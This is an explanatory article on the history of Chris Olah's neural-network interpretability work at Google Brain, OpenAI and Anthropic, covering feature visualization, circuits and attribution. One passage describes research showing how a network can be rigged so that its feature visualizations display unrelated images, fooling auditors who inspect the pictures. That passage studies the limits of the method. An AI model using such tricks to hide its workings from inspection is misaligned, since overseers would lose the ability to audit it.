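# From DeepDream to Claude: Chris Olah's interpretability research at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic

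## What does it mean to interpret a neural network, and what were the three stages of this work?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure sets, so even the engineers who build a network usually cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. Chris Olah, a Canadian machine learning researcher, has worked on this problem since 2015, first at Google, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded.

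On his personal website, Olah describes the work as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison describes the goal well but slightly overstates the chance of success, because nobody wrote source code for a neural network as they did for a compiled program. Researchers have to find out whether a given network contains anything a person could read as an algorithm.

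To interpret a neural network is to name quantities that it computes on the way to its answer and state how it combines them. Measuring a classifier's error rate on ten thousand photographs is useful, but it is not interpretation in this sense. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed a demanding test for such statements: someone who understands a small piece of a network should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

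### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function. In the image networks that Olah's groups studied, the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

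A neuron's activation is the number it outputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which is negative, so the activation is 0. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and one with a negative weight inhibits it.

Many neurons output zero most of the time. In *Curve Detectors*, an article from the OpenAI years, Nick Cammarata and co-authors measured a neuron that responds to curved lines at a particular angle. Its sum before the ReLU averages about −200 over a large collection of photographs, and its activation is above zero in only 11% of cases.

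Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer. The layers between the first and last are called hidden layers, and interpretability research is mostly about them. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations are different for every input. Some interpretability methods examine activations on one input at a time and others examine the weights, and the two approaches support different kinds of conclusions.

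*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes how engineers train an image classifier by showing it millions of labelled examples and gradually adjusting its weights until it gives the classifications they want. The adjustments follow a rule called gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. People choose the arrangement of layers, the data and the measure of error, but they do not choose what any individual neuron will respond to.

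Training rewarded the network only for naming the right category, such as a breed of dog, but it still developed curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curves. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that Olah is fond of saying AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape. Nobody can therefore tell from a network's design whether a neuron means anything. In 2020, Olah and Cammarata's group thought that most neurons, or at least most of the right combinations of neurons, were understandable, but acknowledged that many colleagues thought past examples of meaningful neurons were mistakes.

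### A convolutional image classifier: InceptionV1

Nearly all the early work concerns one network, GoogLeNet, which the interpretability papers also call InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it at Google for the 2014 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and it won the classification task. They named it after an older network called LeNet and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. The paper's parameter counts for each layer add up to just under 7 million.

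InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small detectors at every position in the image. A detector with a 3×3 filter computes its activation from a three-by-three patch of neighbouring positions in the layer below, and repeats the calculation with the same weights across the grid. Because the weights are shared, the network doesn't have to learn to detect a dog's ear separately in the corner and in the middle of a photograph. Sharing also reduces the number of weights. One early convolution in InceptionV1 connects 64 detectors to 192 detectors through 3×3 filters, which takes 3 × 3 × 64 × 192 = 110,592 weights. It runs at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so without sharing it would need about 347 million. The output of a layer is a block of numbers with two spatial dimensions and a third for the detectors, which researchers call channels. The layer mixed4a has a grid of 14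 by 14 positions and 512 channels, so a single photograph produces 100,352 activations there.

The word "neuron" is used loosely. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses it for one channel at one position, where a channel is the same detector at all positions. Later papers often call the whole channel a neuron, because all the copies of the detector share their weights. By that definition, the layer mixed4a has 512 neurons.

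The grid shrinks from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14 to 7 by 7 as an image passes through the network, while the number of channels usually grows, reaching 1,024 at the end. Each later detector thus covers a larger part of the picture. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) illustrates the progression with three layers. Mixed3b detects textures and simple patterns, mixed4c detects things like eyes, leaves and water, and mixed5b detects combinations that come close to the final categories. A last set of weights turns the 1,024 channels, averaged over the grid, into one score per category, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities.

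*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) explains that Olah's group chose this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful compared with those of other models, though the researchers did not yet know why. This was a sensible way to start, but it makes the network a poor basis for generalizing to others. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the network in 2026 and recalls that the original team nonetheless found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he describes retraining the model with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and data, and he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that the old architecture and weak tools explain the earlier result.

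### A transformer language model

The models at Anthropic are transformers that process text. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding starts a running list of numbers at that token's position, called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no computing itself, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the streams of some tokens into the stream of another. For token i, a head computes the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ over the present and earlier tokens, where Aᵢⱼ is how strongly token i attends to token j and vⱼ is the information taken from j. A multilayer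 perceptron (MLP) layer handles each position separately and contains ordinary neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a logit for every possible next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, repeats the pair of layers 96 times.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and computes the logits directly from that embedding. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", since that depends only on the current token, but it can't use earlier words because only attention moves information between positions.

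### Directions in activation space

At one position in one photograph, the layer mixed4a produces 512 activations. This list of numbers is a point, or vector, in a space with 512 dimensions, where each neuron is one axis. Researchers call this the layer's activation space.

A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. To measure how strongly an activation vector h points along a direction v, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products: h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … . If there are two neurons with activations 5 and 10, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gets the value 3 + 8 = 11, and the direction (1, 0) gets 5, the first neuron's activation. A single neuron is therefore a special case of a direction. It isn't obvious which directions are worth studying.

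*Feature Visualization* adds together a neuron that responds to black-and-white images and another that responds to mosaics. An image made to excite the sum looks like a black-and-white mosaic. The paper also shows one neuron, number 55 in layer mixed4e, that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars, and concludes that neurons may be the wrong unit for understanding a network. But directions chosen at random were no better. Szegedy and co-workers had earlier found them as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and co-workers had found neurons meaningful more often. *Feature Visualization* reports experience broadly consistent with both results, in that random directions often seemed interpretable, but at a lower rate than single neurons. The paper acknowledges that Olah and his colleagues had almost no idea how to select good directions.

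In this line of research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a language model's whole residual stream, along with the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the individual numbers in the stream to correspond to features, and researchers have to find feature directions some other way than by examining those numbers one at a time.

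### Two questions from 2017

By 2017, research on the insides of neural networks had two main threads, which *Feature Visualization* described. In the first, researchers try to find out what a part of a network responds to. They use the technique of feature visualization, generating an image that makes a chosen neuron or channel as active as possible. In the second, called attribution, they look for what led to a particular output, such as part of a photograph or certain neurons inside the network.

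Someone can know what a neuron responds to and how active it is, and still be wrong about how much it affects the network's output. Suppose a neuron that responds to floppy ears has an activation of 10 on some photograph, but its weight to the score for "Labrador retriever" is 0.01. It contributes 0.1 to that score. Another neuron with an activation of only 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6, so it matters more even though it is less active.

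It is also easy to mislabel a neuron by looking only at the photographs that activate it most. For the curve neuron in *Curve Detectors*, many of these photographs show clocks, so a researcher might label it a clock detector. Cammarata and co-authors used attribution to find which part of each picture activated the neuron, and found that it was the curved edge.

Multiplying activations by weights, as in the Labrador example, is exact when one layer feeds directly into the next, at least up to the ReLU. It is not exact across several layers, because each ReLU in between may switch on or off as its inputs change. Researchers then have to approximate, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that no method was clearly right and that there was some reason to think all the existing ones were slightly wrong.

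### The three stages

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*, Olah worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, for three years from 2015. He then led interpretability at OpenAI until 2020, when he left with several colleagues who went on to found Anthropic. Publications lag behind these moves. One of the main OpenAI results, on neurons in CLIP, a model that connects images with text, came out in 2021, after he had left.

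The subject of the work changed from images to language between the second and third stages. The third stage has since changed direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside networks, but that over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months.

| Years | Employer | Olah's role | Models studied | Main place of publication |
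|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Google Brain | Intern, later research scientist | Image classifiers, mainly InceptionV1 | Google's research blog, then the online journal *Distill* |
| 2018–2020 | OpenAI | Head of the interpretability team | InceptionV1 and other image models, later CLIP | *Distill*, including its Circuits thread |
| 2021 to December 2026 | Anthropic | Co-founder and interpretability research lead | Transformer language models, from two-layer toys to Claude | Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's own site |

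## How did DeepDream lead to pictures of what a single neuron detects?

On 18 June 2015 Google's research blog published a post by two software engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, and an intern, Chris Olah. To see what an image classifier had learned, they kept its weights fixed and adjusted the picture, whereas in training a computer adjusts the weights and keeps the photographs fixed.

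They began with random noise and changed the pixels little by little to raise the network's score for "banana". This did not work very well until they required the image to share some statistics with photographs, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels, and then recognizable bananas appeared. The result surprised them because they had trained the network only to tell categories of images apart, yet it evidently contained much of the information needed to draw such images too.

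Images of this kind can reveal errors that don't show up in an accuracy score. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the training photographs may never have included a dumbbell without someone holding it. If the test photographs also include arms, a classifier that relies on the arm will still give the right answer.

For the version that became famous as DeepDream, the engineers took an ordinary photograph, picked a layer rather than a target category, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detected. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* gives the quantity to maximize as the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations. The slope of a² is 2a, so, other things being equal, a neuron with an activation of 10 has ten times as much influence on the next change to the picture as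 a neuron with an activation of 1, and a neuron with an activation of 0 has none. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird therefore becomes more like a bird, which raises the bird-related activations further. Early layers produced strokes and ornaments, and later ones produced whole animals, because the training photographs were mostly of animals. In other examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas.

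A DeepDream picture is poor evidence about any single neuron because it mixes the features of a whole layer with the content of the original photograph. To see what one neuron detects, a researcher has to start from noise and maximize only that neuron's activation.

That idea was older than DeepDream. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, which appeared in the same month as the Google post, trace it to Dumitru Erhan and co-workers in 2009. Erhan's method is gradient ascent on the image. It works like the gradient descent used in training, except that it changes pixels instead of weights and raises the neuron's activation a instead of lowering an error:

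x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image and η sets the size of the step. In 2013, Karen Simonyan and co-workers used gradients to make pictures for a classifier's output categories, and got slightly discernible images by penalizing large pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues kept that penalty and added three more corrections. They blurred the image every few steps, zeroed the faintest pixels, and zeroed pixels that contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the results. They considered the pictures the best yet for a large network, but choosing settings by eye favours pictures that people like over pictures that accurately show what the neuron detects.

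### What to maximize

In November 2017 Olah and Mordvintsev returned to the subject in an article with Ludwig Schubert. It surveys the tricks that researchers had accumulated and presents the three's own method. It begins with the choice of objective.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What the picture is about |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One detector's activation at one position | A pattern at that spot |
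| Channel | The same detector's activation across all positions | The detector in general |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Sum of squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer responds to |
| Class logit | A category's score before the softmax | Evidence for the category |
| Class probability | A category's score after the softmax | The category relative to its rivals |

Olah and his co-authors used the channel objective for most of their pictures. For whole categories they preferred to optimize the logit rather than the probability. One possible reason is that the softmax can raise a category's probability just because another category's logit falls. Suppose there are only two categories and both have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second category's logit to −2 raises the first category's probability to 98%, although the picture contains no more evidence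 for the first category than before. Another possible explanation they mention is that the softmax is hard to optimize through.

### Why the first attempts look like noise

Plain gradient ascent on a neuron usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture that the neuron nonetheless responds to strongly. Olah and his co-authors thought these textures were closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong.

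Nobody fully understood where the texture came from. *Feature Visualization* points to the steps where a network shrinks its grid by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, which they called tentative. In the first layer of their network, the five edge detectors for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. For the second layer to use both kinds of information, its weights from the fine detectors probably have to be larger. The gradient passes back through those same weights, so it exaggerates fine detail. Both explanations could be right.

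The article sorts the remedies, which researchers call regularization, into three families.

Frequency penalties reduce the fine texture directly, either by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. Edges are also fine detail, so these methods suppress some of what the neuron detects. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves edges, reduces the damage slightly.

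Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image by a small random amount before each optimization step. A texture that activates the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place no longer does so after these changes, but a picture of an ear still activates the neuron when it is moved a few pixels.

Learned priors keep the image realistic by using a second model that has learned what photographs look like. One approach is to search only among the pictures that an image generator can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator.

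Every remedy has this difficulty to some degree. The method produces adversarial noise if it has no constraint, while the strongest possible constraint reduces it to searching through real photographs, which leaves little point in optimizing anything.

### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

The 2017 article's main technical contribution was to change the coordinates in which the computer takes its steps. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up the detail. The Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths of these waves, and its inverse converts them back. Photographs have much more energy in the low frequencies than in the high ones.

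Olah and his co-authors therefore described the image by a list of numbers z, one for each wave, and multiplied each by a scaling factor w that is larger for slow waves:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

The optimizer changes z, which is multiplied by w to produce the image x that the network receives. If w is 1 for a slow wave and 0.1 for a fast one, ordinary gradient steps change the fast wave in the image a hundred times less for the same gradient. This is because the gradient is multiplied by 0.1 on its way back to z, and the resulting change in z is multiplied by 0.1 again when it becomes part of the image. Adam, the optimizer in their recipe, evens out step sizes across parameters, which removes roughly one of the two factors. They treated colour similarly, measuring how red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs and switching to colour coordinates that don't vary together.

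Mathematicians call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. Unlike a penalty, it does not alter which images are best, and fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing toward it. But there are many local optima, and the coordinates affect which one the search reaches. Mordvintsev had found earlier that evening out the frequencies in the gradient changed the pictures radically, and Olah worked out that this was equivalent to taking steps in a different basis. They could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also works as a hidden constraint. Gradient ascent without it kept improving for as long as they ran it, which suggests that preconditioning only adds speed, but it also reduced the noise when they turned off every other remedy.

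The published recipe combines preconditioning with transformations. It runs for 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program

1. pads the image by 16 pixels to avoid effects at the border,
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels,
3. rescales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05,
4. rotates it by up to 5 degrees either way,
5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and
6. crops off the padding.

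The group used this recipe and Lucid, a code library they released alongside it, to make pictures for every channel in InceptionV1. Google's announcement of the article showed a selection ordered by layer, from edges in the early layers to whole objects in the later ones.

### Diversity and unit 4e:55

A single picture can be accurate and still mislead. The picture for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a shows two eyes under a downward curve, so it is easy to guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. To check such guesses, Olah and his co-authors made several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that favors differences between them.

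The term comes from work on transferring artistic style. For each picture, the program computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, that records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i at a position) × (activation of channel j at the same position)

The sum runs over all positions, so G captures the picture's textures and ignores its layout. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between the Gram matrices, added up over all pairs of pictures:

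C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is written out as one long vector. Maximizing C along with the activation gives pictures that all excite the unit but differ in style.

Some of the new pictures for unit 143 had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all had a texture like fur. The photographs that activate the unit also had this texture, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture happen to resemble a dog's coat. Forcing the pictures to differ can also introduce unrelated features, such as stray eyes, and may divide a category unnaturally. For example, a unit in mixed5a responds to many kinds of balls, but its pictures do not separate neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

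Fur and balls are each a single idea, but some neurons respond to unrelated things. Unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, or 4e:55 for short, responds to cats, foxes and cars, and all three appear both in its diverse pictures and in the photographs that activate it. No wider concept covers a fox and a car bonnet but leaves out most other things, so a better label would not solve the problem. In 2017 such neurons, later called polysemantic, gave Olah and his co-authors reason to doubt that neurons were the right unit of analysis, but their article proposed no alternative. Polysemantic neurons became a serious obstacle when the group at OpenAI began to read the weights.

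### Do the pictures help anyone predict a neuron?

*Feature Visualization* argues for optimizing pictures, rather than just listing the photographs that activate a neuron most, because optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany it. Dogs' eyes usually come with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two the neuron responds to. An optimized picture should contain only what raises the activation. Another example in favour of optimization comes from Yosinski and colleagues, whose network had a channel that responded to dogs' faces and, less strongly, to flowers. The optimized pictures partly showed the flowers, while the nine photographs with the highest activations had none.

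This argument is reasonable, but nobody tested it on people for three years. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on a network's intermediate layers, using InceptionV1 and the 2017 recipe. In the main comparison, ten participants saw, on each trial, a set of images that strongly activate a channel and a set that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

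Participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were optimized pictures. When they were photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline, participants were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so the optimized pictures did help. Photographs also did better in a second experiment with 23 participants, by 91% to 72%, and there was no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels the researchers had chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published pictures are unrepresentative.

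A defender of feature visualization could object that the test favours photographs, because participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how networks behave on real images. That is fair, but it doesn't settle the argument about causes, because people can match photographs to each other without knowing which part of them the neuron responds to.

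In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal argument directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a greyish square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes rather than whole faces should do well at this. The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, with separate groups for each type of reference image.

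| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized pictures | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixtures of both, or photographs blurred except at the key spot | 66–67% |

Optimized pictures helped, but no more than the alternatives did. Even always picking the copy in which the main object is less covered, without considering the channel, scored 63%. Squares of a fixed size may not fit the part of the image that matters, so a finer test might still find an advantage. Optimization does separate causes from correlates in principle, but there is no good evidence so far that people can identify the causes better from optimized pictures than from photographs.

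Olah's group tuned the method for InceptionV1, so it might work less well on other networks. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs again helped more than optimized pictures. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and with optimized pictures, more accurate networks tended to be less interpretable.

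Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the two-choice test itself. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently because the weakly activating references let them rule out one answer. This effect makes raw scores from different networks hard to compare, and it probably inflated the 82% and 92% as well. It doesn't explain away the gap between those two scores, however. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and photographs still led to higher scores, 73% against about 65%.

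### Pictures that have nothing to do with the neuron

An optimized picture can be clear but wrong, which is more dangerous than being hard to interpret. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimized pictures show anything.

Their trick relies on the fact that an optimized image looks unlike a photograph at every stage, from the initial noise to the final picture. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images in the course of optimization. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. They built a new unit A out of the two, in effect as follows, with k a very large number:

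A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During optimization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the resulting picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the entire last layer of InceptionV1, and in one version made the pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy. An inspector who relied on the pictures to audit a company's model would not notice this kind of manipulation.

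Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1, without such a trap. If a picture for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They measured this by correlating activations layer by layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, cat pictures were about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This result is more damaging than the trap, because few networks contain such a trap, while this experiment used the standard method on the network for which it works best. The experiment covered only the output categories, which the researchers chose because the right answer is known for them.

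They also proved that the problem has no general solution for neural networks. Optimization finds, at best, the input where a function is highest, which does not reveal how the function behaves elsewhere. For any rule that makes predictions from a unit's maximum and minimum, there is another unit with the same maximum and minimum on which the rule does no better than always guessing the halfway value. The proof concerns what can be guaranteed, so it is compatible with the 82% that Borowski's participants achieved. Trained networks evidently behave better than the worst case, but a researcher cannot tell from the pictures when they don't.

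Geirhos and colleagues, who thank Olah for discussions, recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence. The 2017 article similarly warned that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself, and it used photographs to check guesses about fur.

### Attempts to repair the method

The 2017 recipe also fails on newer, deeper networks, however many random transformations one adds, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. The pictures have far more energy in the fast waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over real photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phase, which determines where the crests fall. People recognize objects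 mainly by phase, so little of interest should be lost. A doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), describes a test on output categories, similar to the one with covered squares. Among its 174 participants, the type of visualization did significantly affect how well people predicted the network's behavior.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximizing activations. This discourages the endless repetition of one motif. Görgün and colleagues had a separate model, CLIP, name the category in pictures made from a common network called ResNet50. CLIP was right for 7% of the pictures from the 2017 method, 13% of those from MACO and 67% of those from VITAL, compared with 69% of photographs. VITAL also did best in a study with 58 people. But it needs reference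 photographs, which bring back things that merely appear alongside what a neuron detects, and optimization was meant to remove these. For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its estimated relevance, to keep grass, for example, out of the picture for a neuron that detects a bird's beak.

The newest proposal goes further in the same direction. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximizing an activation s(x) minus a penalty λR(x) is the same as finding the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty thus acts as a crude theory of what images look like, and its preferences get mixed into the picture. In a space with so many dimensions, the most probable point can also be very unlike a typical one. They prefer to draw samples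 from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, which they approximate with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and β sets how strongly the feature counts. Four people rated the results for 100 features at 2.92 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.92 for MACO. That is a small study, and the raters saw only generated images, so it doesn't show whether the method beats plain photographs. It also revives the old worry about learned priors, and Zhou and colleagues accept that their generator may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns to which the network really responds.

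Researchers have applied the original idea to models other than image classifiers. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes optimizing images for a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area known to respond to faces, the method produced faces, but the image with the highest predicted response was not the one that looked most like a face. The paper recommends choosing examples by inspecting several runs, which is sensible for illustration but reintroduces the problem of selecting by eye.

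In their tests of newer networks, Colin and colleagues now show participants synthetic pictures and photographs together instead of comparing the two. They add maps of where in each photograph the feature is active, then ask participants to click on the feature in a new image or describe it in words. Of the six networks tested, participants felt most confident describing the features of DINOv2, but it ranked last when they had to locate those features.

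## How did the researchers try to explain a whole decision by an image classifier?

A picture of what a neuron detects doesn't show how the network uses that information. Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher at Google Brain, acknowledged this gap in their 2017 work when they announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018. With five co-authors, they tried to follow single decisions, such as the one InceptionV1 makes about a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. The network finds evidence for both "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", and they wanted to see which detectors supply it. Mordvintsev had built interfaces for this kind of analysis in 2015, and Olah generalized them and added attribution in 2017.

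### Hidden layers instead of pixels

At the time, researchers usually explained a classification with a saliency map, a heat map over the photograph that highlights the pixels with the most influence on one label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that pixels may be the wrong unit of explanation, because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours and has little to do with an idea like "Labrador". It also objects that a map covers only one label at a time. Even a good map that highlights a dog's head doesn't show whether the network used the ears, the fur or the outline.

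Olah and his co-authors therefore looked for the causes of a decision in the hidden layers. But a statement like "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means nothing, even to an expert. So they paired each neuron's activation with a picture optimized to activate that neuron, and sorted the pairs by the size of the activation. They called the result a semantic dictionary. For a patch of the photograph that contains the puppy's ear, a reader sees pictures of floppy ears and fur instead of a column of numbers.

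They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. But a semantic dictionary is only as reliable as its pictures, and the later experiments with human participants suggest that photographs would often have worked better.

### Activation times gradient

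To estimate how much a channel contributed to a label, they multiplied its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the label's logit rises as that activation rises:

contribution of channel i = aᵢ × ∂logit/∂aᵢ

The table applies this formula to three channels at one position in a photograph of a Labrador. All the numbers are invented.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient, "Labrador" | Contribution | Gradient, "tiger cat" | Contribution |
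|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.25 | −2.0 |
| Dog snout | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Grass | 12 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Sum | | | 6.6 | | −2.4 |

The grass channel is the most active, so it would come first in the semantic dictionary, but it adds the same small amount to both labels and so doesn't affect the difference between them. The floppy-ear channel accounts for 6 of the 9 points by which the two sums differ.

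Adding up the contributions of all channels at one position shows how much that part of the image mattered, and adding up one channel's contributions over all positions shows how much that detector mattered. Replacing the label's logit with a later channel's activation gives attribution between hidden layers, so a reader can trace "Labrador" back to the floppy-ear detector and then to the earlier channels that excited it.

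For the maps of positions, the group also altered the gradient to reduce the noise from pooling. Pooling in InceptionV1 keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, but the group shared the gradient among all of them in proportion to their size. They also cancelled out the checkerboard pattern. These changes make the maps easier to read, but the maps no longer show the exact gradient of the original network.

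### When the contributions are wrong

The formula assumes that the gradient would stay the same if the activation fell to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a later neuron computes max(0, a + b − 10), and that a and b are both 8. The neuron's activation is 6. Both gradients are 1, so the formula assigns a contribution of 8 to each input, 16 in total. Turning off either input alone would lower the activation by 6, to zero.

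How the 6 is divided between a and b also depends on which we raise first. If we start from zero and raise a first, the output stays at 0 until b rises, so b gets all the credit, and the reverse happens if we raise b first. Olah and his co-authors call this path dependence and mention that it might make the whole idea of attribution flawed. A method called integrated gradients chooses one path by convention. It raises all inputs together from a baseline, usually zero, and averages the gradient along the way. Here the gradient is 0 for the first 62.5% of the path and 1 for the rest, so each input gets 0.375 × 8 = 3, and the contributions add up correctly to 6.

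The group was not worried about attribution between adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear. Over longer distances, they believed path dependence was not the main problem because, in their experience, attributing an output to high-level features gave much more consistent results than attributing it to pixels. This is plausible, since fewer nonlinear steps lie between a late layer and the output, but their belief was based on impressions rather than measurements.

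Other researchers at Google Brain were finding faults with saliency maps at the same time. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, which Olah's group cited, built two networks that classify handwritten digits identically. The second takes images with a constant m added to every pixel, and its first-layer biases compensate:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

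The gradients are also identical, but multiplying them by the input gives different maps. In the first network, the black background has the value 0 and can't receive credit. In the second, m is −1, so the background is −1 and can receive credit, while the white strokes of the digit are 0 and can't. Integrated gradients had the same fault with some baselines, and Kindermans and colleagues could choose a shift that made a checkerboard appear in the map. I think this objection is weaker for hidden layers.

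 Zero has a natural meaning there, since it is what a ReLU neuron outputs when it does not detect its feature.

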